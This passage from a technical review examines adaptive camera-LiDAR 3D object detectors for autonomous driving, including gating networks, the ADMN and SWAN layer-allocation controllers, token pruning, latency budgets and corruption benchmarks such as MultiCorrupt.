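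On nuScenes, EMC2 scored 72.4 on mAP and 73.2 on NDS, compared with 68.5 and 71.4 for BEVFusion. Its average latency on the Orin was 229 ms, more than twice the paper's 100 ms limit. Even the fast expert exceeded that limit on KITTI. The nuScenes comparison omits latency for the other detectors, so the evidence that EMC2 is faster than they are comes only from KITTI.

EMC2 and EcoFusion's rule gate both run more computation when conditions are hard, but Alikhani, Kanduri and colleagues (2024), in *Context and Noise Aware Resilience for Autonomous Driving Applications*, found that a larger network does not always recover more from poor data. They tested several 2D detectors on nuScenes images with and without added noise. The largest, a version of Faster R-CNN, was best on clean images, but on noisy images a reduced version with half the latency beat it in every setting they tried. In a night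 scene, a YOLO detector that ran 70% faster did as well or better. Choosing the best detector for each type of noise and scene made inference up to 1.83 times as fast with the same average confidence. However, confidence is a weak measure of accuracy, and the choice relied on knowing beforehand how each detector performs in each condition.

### Choosing by motion or by sensor readings

*DyRoNet* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses motion to choose between a smaller and a larger 2D detector. Its gate subtracts the previous camera image from the current one and passes the difference through two small layers, which make the choice. The difference is large when the scene moves quickly past the camera. In tests on Argoverse-HD, a driving video dataset made for streaming evaluation, the best pairing scored 37.8, the same as the larger detector alone, and took 37.6 ms instead of 39.6 ms. However,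 the gate sent 99.98% of frames to the larger detector, so the 2 ms saving probably came from differences in timing rather than from switching. With another family of detectors, the gate sent 95% of frames to the smaller network.

The cause may be the training target, which favours the branch with the lowest product of loss and a softmax of running time. A softmax converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, but the shares depend on the units. For branches that take 25 and 29 ms, the shares are 0.02 and 0.98 if the times are in milliseconds, so the target almost always favours the faster branch. If the times are in seconds, the shares are nearly equal, and speed hardly affects the choice.

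Gates can also settle on one branch even when training doesn't reward saving time. *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) blends a LiDAR branch, a radar branch and a fused branch according to the weather. With simple training, the gate relied on the fused branch almost regardless of conditions. The researchers corrected this by also training the gate to recognize the weather and giving every branch at least a tenth of the total weight. The system runs all three branches on every frame, so it gains robustness but saves no computation.

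*t-READi* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) keeps one large network and switches only small parts of it. It trains a set of extra layers for each type of degraded data, such as fog, snow, blur or bad exposure, and leaves most of the weights unchanged. In simulated fog, the adapted network was on average 15% more accurate than the original and 2% less accurate than one fully retrained for fog. The system uses sensor readings such as brightness to choose the set of layers. Hu and colleagues explain that a simple filter can rate the quality of an image but that rating a LiDAR point cloud is much harder, and they leave choosing layers from the input data alone to future work. The method greatly reduces the overhead of switching but does not reduce computation, since inference takes about 3% longer.

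### Keeping a fast detector running

If a gate picks the wrong detector, the frame has no other result to fall back on. *CADENet* (Khairy and Elias, 2026) proposes a way around this for camera images in bad weather. A small YOLO detector processes every frame in about 23 ms, while a parallel thread cleans up the same image, for example by removing haze or rain streaks, and passes it to a larger YOLO detector. The larger detector's results arrive 90 to 160 ms later, or three to five frames behind at 30 frames a second, so the system moves its boxes forward using each object's estimated motion and merges them with the current ones. Earlier systems clean the image before running the detector, which delays the results and, according to *C2FXNet* (2026), often needs a lot of computation.

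The experiments tested only part of this design. Khairy and Elias used 1,327 still images from DAWN, a bad-weather dataset, and compared the larger detector on original and cleaned-up images. Still images cannot test the step that moves late boxes forward. The benchmark also ran the parts one after another, so it did not test whether the fast detector stays fast while the second thread uses the same graphics processor. Even when the fast detector ran alone, its latency had a standard deviation of 12 ms. A run one standard deviation slower than average would take 35 ms, longer than the 33 ms between frames.

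Cleaning up the images did little for accuracy. Recall rose by one percentage point, as the detector found 101 more labelled objects but also drew 199 more boxes that matched no label. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose by 2.3 points in snow and fell by 0.8 in fog. Khairy and Elias argue that some of the new boxes mark real objects that the labellers could not make out in the original images. This is plausible, but confirming it would require relabelled images. In one foggy night scene, headlights disrupted the haze removal, and the detector missed every object it had found before the cleanup.

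These results assume the weather is always identified correctly, because the benchmark used the true labels to pick the filter. In a separate test, the system's rules, which use measures such as contrast and colour saturation, identified the weather correctly in 40.4% of images. They were right for 97% of the snow images but only 9% of the foggy ones, most of which they classified as snow. A larger image-and-text model runs in the background to settle uncertain cases, but the paper does not report its accuracy on these images.

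The merging step also has a flaw. It weights the fast detector's boxes by a patch's reliability, R, and the late boxes by 1 − R, which is meant to make the cleaned-up image count for more where the original is poor. The formula is R = 1 − H/4, where H is the entropy of the patch's brightness values, which measures how varied they are. A featureless grey patch, as in dense fog, has an entropy near zero and an R near 1. As printed, the formula gives the original image the most weight where fog has erased the detail, although the paper says a high R indicates a sharp patch.

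Running the small detector on every frame is still a sound idea, because choosing the wrong filter cannot delay its boxes. But this uses more computation, so it suits a computer with spare capacity.

### What each gate measures

None of these gates measures sensor quality directly. Each uses something easier to obtain, which leaves a gap in what it can detect.

| Signal | System | Work before choosing | What it can miss |
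|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report, map and time | EcoFusion, rule gate | None | A dirty lens or lost LiDAR beams |
| Predicted loss | EcoFusion, learned gates | Stems for all sensors | Conditions absent from training |
| Distance and confidence of candidates | EMC2 | LiDAR features and candidate regions | Objects that produce no candidate |
| Difference between images | DyRoNet | Two small layers | Poor data in a slow-moving scene |
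| Brightness and similar readings | t-READi | Almost none | Most LiDAR degradation |
| Contrast, colour and edges | CADENet | Simple image statistics | Weather types that look alike |

External context takes the least computation of any signal, and it is the only one that lets a vehicle switch off a sensor before using it. In HydraFusion, the rule gate, which relies on external context, did surprisingly well. When the system could run only one branch and used standard merging, the rule gate scored 77.59 and the learned attention gate scored 67.43. With three branches, the attention gate scored higher, at 78.51 to 76.37. The attention gate was poor at finding the single best branch but better at finding a good group.

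That comparison favoured the rules, because they took the correct scene type from the dataset's own descriptions. CADENet's 40.4% shows how much accuracy a system can lose when it must infer the weather from its images. A weather service avoids that problem, but it reports conditions for an area, not for the road just ahead. Categories can also overlap, as in a snowy city at night, and someone has to rewrite the rules whenever the sensors or detectors change.

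Predicted loss relates most directly to the decision because it estimates how well each configuration will do on the current frame. The gate does not have to identify whether fog, mud or a crowded street makes the frame hard. However, this approach needs labelled examples of every condition, and its errors are hard to detect while driving because the true loss is not available.

Proposal confidence reflects both sensor quality and scene complexity. A candidate may have low confidence because the LiDAR has lost beams or because the object is a partly hidden cyclist, and EMC2 responds to both in the same way. That is reasonable if a larger network helps in both cases. The confidence signal is also available late, because the gate must wait for the LiDAR features and candidate regions. It covers only objects that the LiDAR network has already detected, so a frame with hidden objects can look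 easy, a problem that a later section examines.

### Memory, switching time and coarse choices

EMC2 must keep all 226 million of its parameters in memory but uses an average of 87 million per frame on nuScenes. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 900 MB of weights, of which an average of 350 MB are used per frame. HydraFusion with three active branches used 1,080 MB on the Drive PX2, compared with about 770 MB for a single-sensor detector and 1,239 MB for late fusion. Its memory use is modest because its branches are small and share their stems.

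Loading a detector only when the vehicle needs it takes too long. In Hu and colleagues' tests, loading a 200 MB network took 160 ms on average, longer than the 100 ms between scans of a 10 Hz LiDAR. Switching t-READi's small sets of layers usually took less than 10 ms, and storing them increased memory use by at most about 5%. t-READi is the better choice when the branches would otherwise be copies of one network trained for different weather, but it does not help when the branches need to differ in speed.

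Separate branches are also harder to train, because each one learns from only part of the data. EMC2 handles this by mixing each expert's own scenes with an equal number of others and by sampling rare scene types more often. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with DyRoNet. When they fully retrained each branch on the frames the gate assigned to it, one pairing scored 31.1, below the 31.8 its smaller network had scored alone. Freezing the original weights and training a small addition raised the score to 37.8.

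A fixed set of branches makes it easy to enforce a time limit, because the gate can exclude any configuration whose known latency is too long and choose from the rest. EcoFusion does not do this, and its joint loss does not cap the latency of a hard frame. Adding this check would require one more filter alongside γ.

The choices remain coarse, however. Four sensors can form 15 combinations, but HydraFusion has branches for only seven because more would take too much memory and training. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each additional sensor. EMC2 has only three experts, so a frame slightly too hard for the fast expert moves to one that takes more than twice as long. Removing the middle expert raised average latency from 372.5 to 512.7 ms and lowered accuracy for all three object classes. Dividing a single network's layers among the sensors gives much finer steps while storing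 only one set of backbone weights.

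## Dividing layers between camera and LiDAR

SWAN can run any subset of its 20 backbone layers, which gives about a million configurations from one set of weights. In *ADMN*, an earlier paper from the same group, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the backbones of a two-sensor network to tolerate missing layers, then trained a small controller to choose which layers to run on each input. SWAN keeps both steps but trains its controller differently and adds gates and token dropping.

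### Training backbones to work with layers missing

An ordinary network fails when it loses several layers, because each layer was trained on the output of the one before it. In the ADMN paper, a 12-layer image classifier scored 81.2% with all its layers and 13.7% with seven removed.

LayerDrop, a training method that Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, developed for language networks, largely prevents this. LayerDrop multiplies the correction that each transformer layer adds to its input by a random switch, Q. In the form given in *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), each layer computes

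x_next = x + Q · Layer(x)

where Q is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The switches change throughout training, so every layer learns to work with whichever earlier layers happened to run. With LayerDrop, the same image classifier scored 66.9% after losing seven layers. It scored 2.2 points lower than the ordinary version when all 12 layers ran, so the flexibility has a small price at full depth.

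Fan and colleagues also removed different sets of eight layers from a 16-layer language network to test which layers it needed least. The first and last layers mattered most. Removing a block of neighbouring layers did much more harm than removing every other layer, and searching for the best eight to remove worked only marginally better than removing every other one. However, they removed the same layers for every input, and the network took only one type of input.

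With a drop rate of p, an average of N(1 − p) of a network's N layers run in each training pass, so Fan and colleagues suggest p = 1 − r/N for a network that will later run r layers. For SWAN's smallest setting, 4 layers out of 20, the formula gives 0.8. Wu and colleagues used 0.2, which leaves 16 layers running on average and 4 or fewer about once in 70 million training passes. Fan and colleagues found that networks still work with more layers removed than the formula predicts, but they recommend 0.5 for very small networks. A higher rate might improve SWAN at 4 layers but would probably make it somewhat worse when all 20 run.

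When layers are dropped at random at a rate of 0.2, the chance of dropping all 12 layers of a backbone together is about 4 in a billion. Yet a controller may need to give no layers to a sensor that is producing only noise. ADMN's training therefore removes every layer of a backbone 10% of the time, so the later stages learn to handle features that no layer has processed. SWAN's training also drops whole modalities, to keep the detector from relying too heavily on one sensor.

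Wu and colleagues first trained SWAN's backbones in two separate detectors, a LiDAR-only one for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and a camera-only one for 50. They then loaded both sets of weights into the combined network, using the LiDAR weights for any part the two detectors shared, and trained it for another 12 epochs with LayerDrop still on. They hope other developers will release detectors already trained this way, which would make these steps unnecessary.

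### A controller that ranks every layer

The controller has to assess the quality of the sensor data before either backbone runs, so it must process that data separately. SWAN's controller passes each sensor's data through a small convolutional network and combines the results into a single vector, z. ADMN's controller first shrinks its images to 100 by 100 pixels, because noise is still visible at low resolution.

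To make z describe sensor quality, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the corruption from z alone. Its loss, L_env, is cross-entropy, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The simulated corruptions come with labels, so training the classifier requires no extra annotation.

Corruption labels help most when few layers are available. In Wu's 2026 dissertation, *Adapting Multimodal Systems to Inference Time Variations*, which covers both ADMN and SWAN, ADMN classified events in videos with corrupted sound and images. With 6 of its 24 layers, it was 57.1% accurate when its controller had learned from corruption labels and 46.2% accurate when it had learned only from the classification task. With 16 layers, the version without labels was slightly better, at 67.5% to 66.6%. For data without corruption labels, Wu first trained the controller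 to compress and reconstruct each input, which groups similar corruptions together. That version was 53.0% accurate with 6 layers.

The layer budget is also an input to SWAN's controller. A fixed pattern of sines and cosines represents each allowed budget, and the controller joins the pattern for the current budget to z. It then scores each of the 20 backbone layers, and the b layers with the highest scores run, where b is the budget, whichever sensor they belong to. During training, the budget changes at random from batch to batch, so one controller learns to handle all the allowed budgets. The scores can change with the budget, so the layers chosen under a budget of 8 need not include those chosen under a budget of 4.

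Wu and colleagues trained the controller for 16 epochs on corrupted nuScenes data, with the rest of the network frozen. They minimized

L = L_detection + α₁ · L_env

where L_detection is the detector's usual loss and α₁ sets the weight of the corruption labels. Because the backbones are frozen, the controller can reduce the detection loss only by choosing better layers, and the same backbone weights continue to serve every budget. In the training procedure that Wu and colleagues describe, the corrupted data appear only at this stage. ADMN's backbones, in contrast, had already trained on noisy data, so they could learn to extract more from it.

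### Why choosing the top layers blocks training

A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. Picking the layers with the highest scores breaks this process. Suppose three layers have scores of 2, 0 and 1, with a budget of two layers. The first and third layers run, giving a mask of (1, 0, 1). Raising the second score from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change which layers run, so the loss stays the same and the gradient for that score is zero. If the second score rises past 1, the second layer replaces the third and the loss changes abruptly. The gradient never shows whether the second layer would have been a better choice.

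Reinforcement learning can train a network through such choices by trial and error, but Wu and colleagues avoided it because it often has trouble converging. ADMN and SWAN each replace the hard choice with a different smooth approximation during training.

### ADMN: a hard choice with a borrowed gradient

ADMN adds random noise to each score and converts the results into shares with a softmax:

g_i = −log(−log u_i), with u_i drawn evenly between 0 and 1

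y_i = exp((s_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((s_j + g_j)/τ)

Here s_i is the score of layer i, and g_i is a random number from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The temperature τ controls how sharply the shares favour the top score. (The ADMN paper prints log s_i, but its scores can be negative, and SWAN's appendix describes the noise as added directly to the scores.) ADMN then sets the L largest shares to 1 and the rest to 0, where L is the budget:

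mask = y + stop(top_L(y) − y)

Training treats everything inside stop() as a constant. When the network runs, the two y terms cancel, leaving a mask of only ones and zeros. During training, gradients pass through y as if no rounding had happened. This is called the straight-through estimator.

Without noise and at temperature 1, scores of 2, 0 and 1 give shares of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. With a budget of 2, the mask is (1, 0, 1). The controller now receives a gradient that shows whether a bigger share for the second layer would have reduced the loss. ADMN keeps the temperature at 1 because a low temperature would give one layer a share of nearly 1.

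The noise and the softmax matter a lot at small budgets. When Wu, Yang and colleagues removed both and copied the gradient straight to the raw scores, the average error in a test of locating a small car rose from 25 to 78 cm with a budget of 6 layers, but only from 20.8 to 21.9 cm with 16. They suggest that the noise makes the controller try different combinations, and that the softmax makes layers compete, since one layer's share can grow only if the others shrink.

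That competition is also a weakness. The shares always add up to 1, while the mask adds up to the layer budget L. The same scores give the same shares whether the network runs two layers or ten. Wu and colleagues argue in the SWAN paper that the gradient therefore does not reflect that only the top L layers run.

### How well ADMN worked

In the car test, the network had to estimate the position of a remote-controlled car driving around an indoor track monitored by three sensor stations. The second task was to recognize which of 27 activities a person was doing. Both tasks used ordinary cameras and depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view. The network had 12 layers for each type of sensor.

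In the main test, each sensor had an even chance of being clean or corrupted by strong random (Gaussian) noise. The table shows the average position error for the car, then the accuracy for activities. The equal split gave half the layers to each sensor.

| Layers run | ADMN | Equal split | Camera only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.9 cm, 64.1% | 104.0 cm, 7.7% | 63.3 cm, 29.0% | 64.8 cm, 36.4% |
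| 8 | 22.5 cm, 69.3% | 78.2 cm, 31.5% | 56.9 cm, 34.9% | 52.8 cm, 57.1% |
| 12 | 21.8 cm, 73.1% | 27.4 cm, 53.1% | 58.1 cm, 37.7% | 51.5 cm, 58.6% |
| 16 | 20.8 cm, 73.6% | 22.1 cm, 72.8% | – | – |
| All 24 | 21.1 cm, 72.5% | | | |

With 6 layers, ADMN's error in locating the car was within 4 cm of the full network's, and it used about 75% fewer operations and 60% less time. With 16 layers, it was only slightly better than an equal split, which already gave each sensor enough layers.

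This test suits ADMN unusually well because exactly one sensor is clean in half the samples, and the right decision in those cases is obvious. When the noise instead varied continuously between none and the maximum, ADMN with 6 layers had an error of 53.8 cm on the car task, compared with 31.6 cm for the full network, and its activity accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 45.1%. With noise at a few fixed levels, a small network trained from scratch for 6 layers beat ADMN on the car task, with an error of 39.1 cm against 51.8 cm. On the activity task, the same kind of network scored 3.7%, which is chance level for 27 options.

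Wu's dissertation reports later tests with more realistic damage. In simulated low light, ADMN with 8 layers had an error of 23.9 cm, compared with 18.8 cm for the full network and 45.6 cm for the best alternative with the same backbones. When Wu blurred the camera images, the controller still gave the camera most of the layers, and the results were good. The blurred images meant little to a human viewer but were still more useful than the depth data for locating the car.

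ADMN has three limits that matter for a vehicle:

- Each controller works for only one budget. Training one takes as little as 27 minutes, and a controller adds only 2 to 3% to the network's parameters, so a vehicle could store several. But it would have to load another one each time its computer slowed down.
- The first layer of each backbone always runs, because training was unstable otherwise. With a budget of 6, only four layers are free, and a camera in complete darkness still gets one.
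- It always uses the whole budget, however easy the input is.

Both tasks also require a single answer per sample, either a position or an activity, while a driving detector has to find an unknown number of objects.

### SWAN: a soft version of sorting

SWAN's controller learns through NeuralSort, a smooth approximation of sorting that Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, developed for tasks such as ranking images. A sorted order can be written as a table of ones and zeros, in which row i has a 1 in the column of the i-th largest item. NeuralSort fills the table with fractions instead, so that small changes in the scores produce small changes in the table. For n scores, row i is

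P[i] = softmax( ((n + 1 − 2i) · s − d) / τ )

where s is the list of scores and d lists each score's total distance from all the others. In the middle row, the factor n + 1 − 2i is zero, so the largest fraction goes to the score with the smallest total distance, which is the median. Rows above the middle reward high scores, and rows below it reward low ones.

SWAN adds Gumbel noise to the scores, builds the table, and adds up its first b rows to get the mask. The table below shows the earlier example without noise, for scores of 2, 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 and a budget of 2. The distances add up to 2 + 1 = 3 for the first layer, 2 + 1 = 3 for the second and 1 + 1 = 2 for the third.

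| Step | Layer 1 (score 2) | Layer 2 (score 0) | Layer 3 (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 before softmax, 2s − d | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Row 1 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Row 2 before softmax, 0s − d | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Row 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Mask, sum of rows 1 and 2 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the mask adds up to the budget, 2. With a budget of 1, the mask would be the first row. The gradient therefore depends on how many layers may run, which ADMN's shares do not reflect.

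During training, every layer runs and the mask value m blends the layer's output with its input h:

h_next = m · Layer(h) + (1 − m) · h

In the example, the second layer contributes 23% of its output, so it affects the detection loss and the controller can learn whether to raise its score.

While the car is driving, a layer either runs or doesn't, so the blend has to become a yes-or-no choice by the end of training. Lowering the temperature does this. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax inputs are ten times larger, (10, −30, 0) and (−30, −30, −20), and the mask is (1.00, 0.00, 1.00) to two decimals. Wu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5 divided by the epoch number, so it falls to about 0.03 in the last epoch. Grover and colleagues explain that a lower temperature approximates sorting more closely but makes the gradients noisier.

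NeuralSort suits this task because the largest entry in each of its first k rows always belongs to a different item, as *PiRank* (2020) points out. Another common kind of soft sorting, in which the columns also add up to 1, can pick the same item twice and so select fewer than k. The drawback of NeuralSort's property is that a mask value can exceed 1. If the budget in the example were 3, the third layer's value would be 1.11, so the network would add slightly more than the layer's full correction. This effect also disappears as the temperature falls.

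ADMN rejects a related method that imitates a top-L choice with repeated softmax steps, on the grounds that lowering the temperature would make training longer and more complicated, and that the controller might come to rely on partly active layers that do not exist at run time. SWAN's very low final temperature reduces the risk of relying on partly active layers. Its 16 epochs of training, compared with 10 to 15 for ADMN's controllers, suggest that the added training burden was not serious either, although the two networks are too different for an exact comparison.

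### What the two controllers chose

SWAN's appendix lists the layer scores that each method produced for motion-blurred LiDAR and clean cameras with a budget of 6 layers. ADMN's first layers have no meaningful score because they always run.

| | ADMN | SWAN |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR scores, layers 1 to 8 | always on, −5.82, −0.67, 0.12, −0.57, 0.03, 0.36, −0.17 | 3.00, −3.00, 3.00, −3.00, 3.00, −2.70, −1.89, 2.98 |
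| LiDAR layers chosen | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 8 |
| Highest camera scores | 0.82, 0.74, 0.69, 0.65, 0.62 | −0.74, −1.69, −1.95 |
| Camera layers chosen | 1, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 6 |
| Lowest chosen score | 0.65 | −1.69 |
| Highest rejected score | 0.62 | −1.89 |

Wu and colleagues interpret these numbers as evidence that ADMN's choices are close to arbitrary while SWAN's have a large margin. SWAN's four LiDAR layers do have a large margin, scoring nearly 5 points higher than the best rejected layer, but its last choice, a camera layer, beats the next candidate by only 0.2. With the random noise used in training, the higher-scoring layer still ranks first 55% of the time when its lead is 0.2, and 51% of the time with ADMN's lead of 0.03.

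ADMN's allocation is stronger evidence of a mistake than a near tie is, because two nearly tied layers may be equally useful. ADMN gave five of its six layers to the camera, while SWAN gave four of its six to the blurred LiDAR. In this condition, SWAN's controller had an mAP of 45.2, an equal split 44.2 and ADMN's controller 35.3, so ADMN's allocation did worse than a rule that ignores the data. ADMN's always-on layers can't explain this, because SWAN also used the first layer of each backbone, so the two allocations differ only in the other four layers.

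The LiDAR layers SWAN selects are spread out and include the first and last, much like the pattern that worked best for Fan and colleagues. The controller could have learned any other pattern, so this is some evidence that their finding carries over from language to LiDAR.

### Why early exit cannot enforce a cap

The controller uses its whole budget on every frame, even when the road is empty at noon. Early exit, which stops a network once an intermediate output is confident enough, would reduce computation on easy frames. But it doesn't enforce a budget, because an input that never reaches the confidence threshold runs through every layer.

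Wu, Yang and colleagues point out that poor sensor data makes this worse, because noisy inputs tend to produce low confidence and so go through the whole network. If a car's camera and LiDAR backbones each had their own exits, a foggy image could use all 12 camera layers while a clean LiDAR scan stopped after a few, and the computer would do more work on the less useful data. An exit rule inside one backbone also uses only that sensor's data, so it cannot take into account whether the other sensor has already supplied what the detector needs.

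A system could cap computation by forcing an exit when time runs out. However, this would cut off the frames that had not yet met the confidence rule, and it would always skip the deepest layers. SWAN leaves the cap to the controller and uses a separate mechanism, SkipGate, to reduce computation below that cap.

### SkipGate: checking each allotted layer

SkipGate has one gate for the camera backbone and one for the LiDAR backbone, and each serves all the layers of its backbone. Just before each allotted layer, the gate for that backbone receives:

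- the average of the features that the previous layer produced,
- the controller's quality description, z,
- the position of the current layer in the backbone,
- the number of allotted layers still to come in the same backbone,
- the number of layers allotted to the other sensor.

The last two indicate how much spare capacity the gate has. When the controller allots only four layers in total, each probably matters, but if it allots 16, some are likely to be redundant.

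From these inputs the gate computes a score, and the layer runs if the score is positive. This is a single yes-or-no decision with no ranking involved, so training doesn't need NeuralSort. It uses a simpler relative of ADMN's method:

a = σ((d + g₁ − g₂)/τ)

Here d is the gate's score, g₁ and g₂ are random samples from a Gumbel distribution, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The value a blends the layer's output with its input, as the controller's mask does. The temperature starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.05 by the fifth epoch.

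If training used the detection loss alone, the gates would have little reason to skip anything. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each layer:

L_skip = Σ max(0, d + β) / β_m

with β set to 2 and β_m a scaling constant for each sensor. A layer with a score of 1 adds 3/β_m to the loss, and a layer with a score of −2 or less adds nothing. Without that floor, a gate could keep reducing the loss by making the score of a skipped layer more and more negative, which would save no further computation and make the decision hard to reverse. The total loss is L_detection + α₂ · L_skip, and a larger α₂ makes the gates skip more. Only the gates train in this step, for 16 epochs. They have to come after the controller because they depend on its allocations and its quality description.

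SWAN's appendix shows the effect in two frames with blurred LiDAR and a budget of 16 layers. The controller chose the same 6 LiDAR layers and 10 camera layers for both. In an ordinary street scene, the gates skipped one camera layer, leaving 15 layers. In a scene with very few objects, they skipped all but 4 LiDAR layers and 1 camera layer.

The gates can only remove layers, so the budget remains an upper limit on how many run. However, when the gates skip a LiDAR layer, the camera cannot use the time saved, because the controller has already fixed the allocation.

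For the dissertation, Wu compiled the gates for the indoor car task with TensorRT to reduce their extra latency. On a Jetson Orin, the compiled gates added 10% to the latency at a budget of 6 layers but cut it by 26% at a budget of 20, where there were more layers to skip. The average position error at 20 layers rose from 28.3 to 31.6 cm. Wu could not compile the nuScenes version because both backbones caused problems during conversion, so no one has yet shown how fast a fully compiled SWAN would be on driving data.

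### Dropping tokens before the head

Token pruning comes last and removes background tokens before they reach the detection head. A network of two convolutional layers for each sensor gives every token a weight between 0 and 1, and SWAN rounds the weight to keep the token or drop it. The training loss adds a count of the tokens kept:

L = L_detection + α₃ · (number of tokens kept)

Rounding blocks gradients just as picking the top layers does, so SWAN copies the gradient across the rounding step, the same straight-through method it criticizes in ADMN's controller. The method fits better here because each token gets its own yes-or-no decision, with no fixed total for the gradient to take into account. Without a fixed total, however, token pruning cannot guarantee that it reduces computation.

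Training has two stages of 16 epochs each. In the first, SWAN freezes everything except the pruning network and multiplies unwanted tokens by zero, but still sends them to the head. This identifies tokens whose information the detector doesn't need. Zeroed tokens still take a share of the head's attention, however, so removing them changes the head's calculations. In the second stage, SWAN removes the tokens and trains the head and the pruning network together, so that the head adapts to the shorter list. After the backbones are trained, this is the only stage that changes the original detector's weights.

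On average, SWAN keeps 25.5% of the camera tokens and 48.8% of the LiDAR tokens. In fog, it discards most of the camera tokens, and those it keeps lie around vehicles and other targets. In clear images, the kept tokens follow the targets less closely, probably because the backbones have already mixed information between neighbouring patches, so a token over the road may carry features of the car beside it.

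### Budgets in milliseconds

LiDAR and camera layers take different amounts of time to run, so a budget in milliseconds would cap running time more tightly than a layer count. A version of ADMN already counted each video layer as three audio layers. Wu reports that it scored 51.8% on video classification with a budget equivalent to 12 audio layers, compared with 36.2% for an equal split. The two were level at a budget of 32.

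Wu and colleagues propose that SWAN go down the controller's ranking of layers until it reaches a time limit, which would also change training. Instead of always adding up b rows of the NeuralSort table, training would add rows until their layers filled the time limit, so the number of rows would depend on which layers came first. On an RTX 4090, they measured 3.13 ms for a LiDAR layer and 1.43 ms for a camera layer, so a 10 ms limit has room for three LiDAR layers or six camera layers.

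The SWAN paper leaves this to future work, and Wu's dissertation does it on nuScenes with blurred LiDAR. The time limits cover only the backbone layers. Each limit is the time needed to run an equal number of layers, from one to four, for each sensor.

| Time limit | Equal split, NDS and mAP | SWAN's controller, NDS and mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 36.8, 16.1 | 42.1, 29.8 |
| 10 ms | 45.8, 29.5 | 51.6, 43.5 |
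| 14 ms | 54.8, 44.2 | 55.8, 46.0 |
| 19 ms | 59.3, 51.0 | 60.0, 52.3 |

SWAN's controller divides layers differently when its budget is set in milliseconds instead of layers. With the same blur, it favours the LiDAR under a 4-layer budget but gives all the time to the camera, whose layers are clean and fast, under a limit of 5 or 10 ms. Four LiDAR layers would take 12.5 ms, which exceeds both limits. The 10 ms version had a slightly higher mAP than the 4-layer version, 43.5 to 42.0, but its NDS was 2.8 points lower. It detected objects a little better but described them less accurately, as expected from cameras, which measure depth poorly. If the planner depends on exact positions of nearby cars, the faster allocation may be worse.

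To set SWAN's layer budget while the vehicle drives, Wu built a small network that predicts latency from the number of layers and the GPU's load, active cycles and power draw. Wu trained it by running SWAN at many budgets on an embedded Nvidia computer while another program loaded the GPU with matrix multiplications. On each frame, the system predicts the latency of every available budget and picks the largest one predicted to stay under a set time, which was 30 ms in the test. The budget dropped when the other program became busy and rose again when it went idle.

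The predictor's validation error was 0.82 ms, but a vehicle using it would still need a safety margin for the slowest frames. Wu tested the predictor only on the indoor car task, with two levels of background load and without the gates or token pruning.

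## Testing with degraded sensor data

Ordinary test sets contain few examples of the conditions in which an adaptive detector should help most. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang et al., 2023) splits the nuScenes validation set by time of day and weather. BEVFusion had an mAP of 67.5 on daytime frames and 39.5 at night, but 68.5 on the whole set, so there are too few night frames to affect the total much. Rain made no difference, perhaps because the rain label is imprecise. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence of how a detector performs at night, and even weaker evidence of how it performs in dense fog or with a failing LiDAR.

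Researchers usually test detectors on degraded data by adding simulated damage to clean recordings. Each frame then has a clean and a corrupted version with the same road users and labels, so any difference in a detector's score comes from the damage.

### How benchmarks create corruptions

MultiCorrupt has ten corruptions, each at three severity levels. The last two columns of the table give two detectors' NDS on corrupted data as a share of their NDS on clean data, averaged over the three levels. BEVFusion here is again not the network of the same name by Liang and colleagues.

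| Corruption | Sensors | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | CMT | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Camera | Noise parameter 25, 12, 5 (lower is noisier) | 0.948 | 0.969 |
| Brightness | Camera | Brightness raised by 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.937 | 0.967 |
| Missing cameras | Camera | Images dropped with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Fewer points | LiDAR | 70, 80, 90% of points removed | 0.925 | 0.872 |
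| Fewer beams | LiDAR | 16, 8, 4 of 32 beams left | 0.786 | 0.676 |
| Fog | Both | Visibility of 300, 150, 50 m | 0.806 | 0.752 |
| Snow | Both | Snowfall of 5, 35, 70 mm/h | 0.833 | 0.774 |
| Motion blur | Both | Random jitter of 0.06, 0.10, 0.13 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| Spatial misalignment | Both | Sensors 1°, 2°, 3° out of line, with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.809 | 0.705 |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | Frames frozen with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.788 | 0.742 |

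To simulate fog, Beemelmanns and colleagues use a physical model that weakens LiDAR echoes and shortens the sensor's range. They then use the model's settings to add matching fog to the camera images. For snow, they model snowflakes as opaque spheres scattered through the air and calculate how wet ground reflects the LiDAR pulses.

Losing beams does more harm than losing the same number of points at random. The three beam levels leave 29% of the points on average and the random levels only 20%, yet both detectors scored much higher on the random levels, presumably because the remaining points still cover every direction. A controller that judged LiDAR quality by counting points would therefore underestimate the harm from beam loss.

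Beemelmanns and colleagues call the share of the clean score that a detector keeps its resistance ability:

RA = (1/3) · Σ (over levels) NDS_corrupted / NDS_clean

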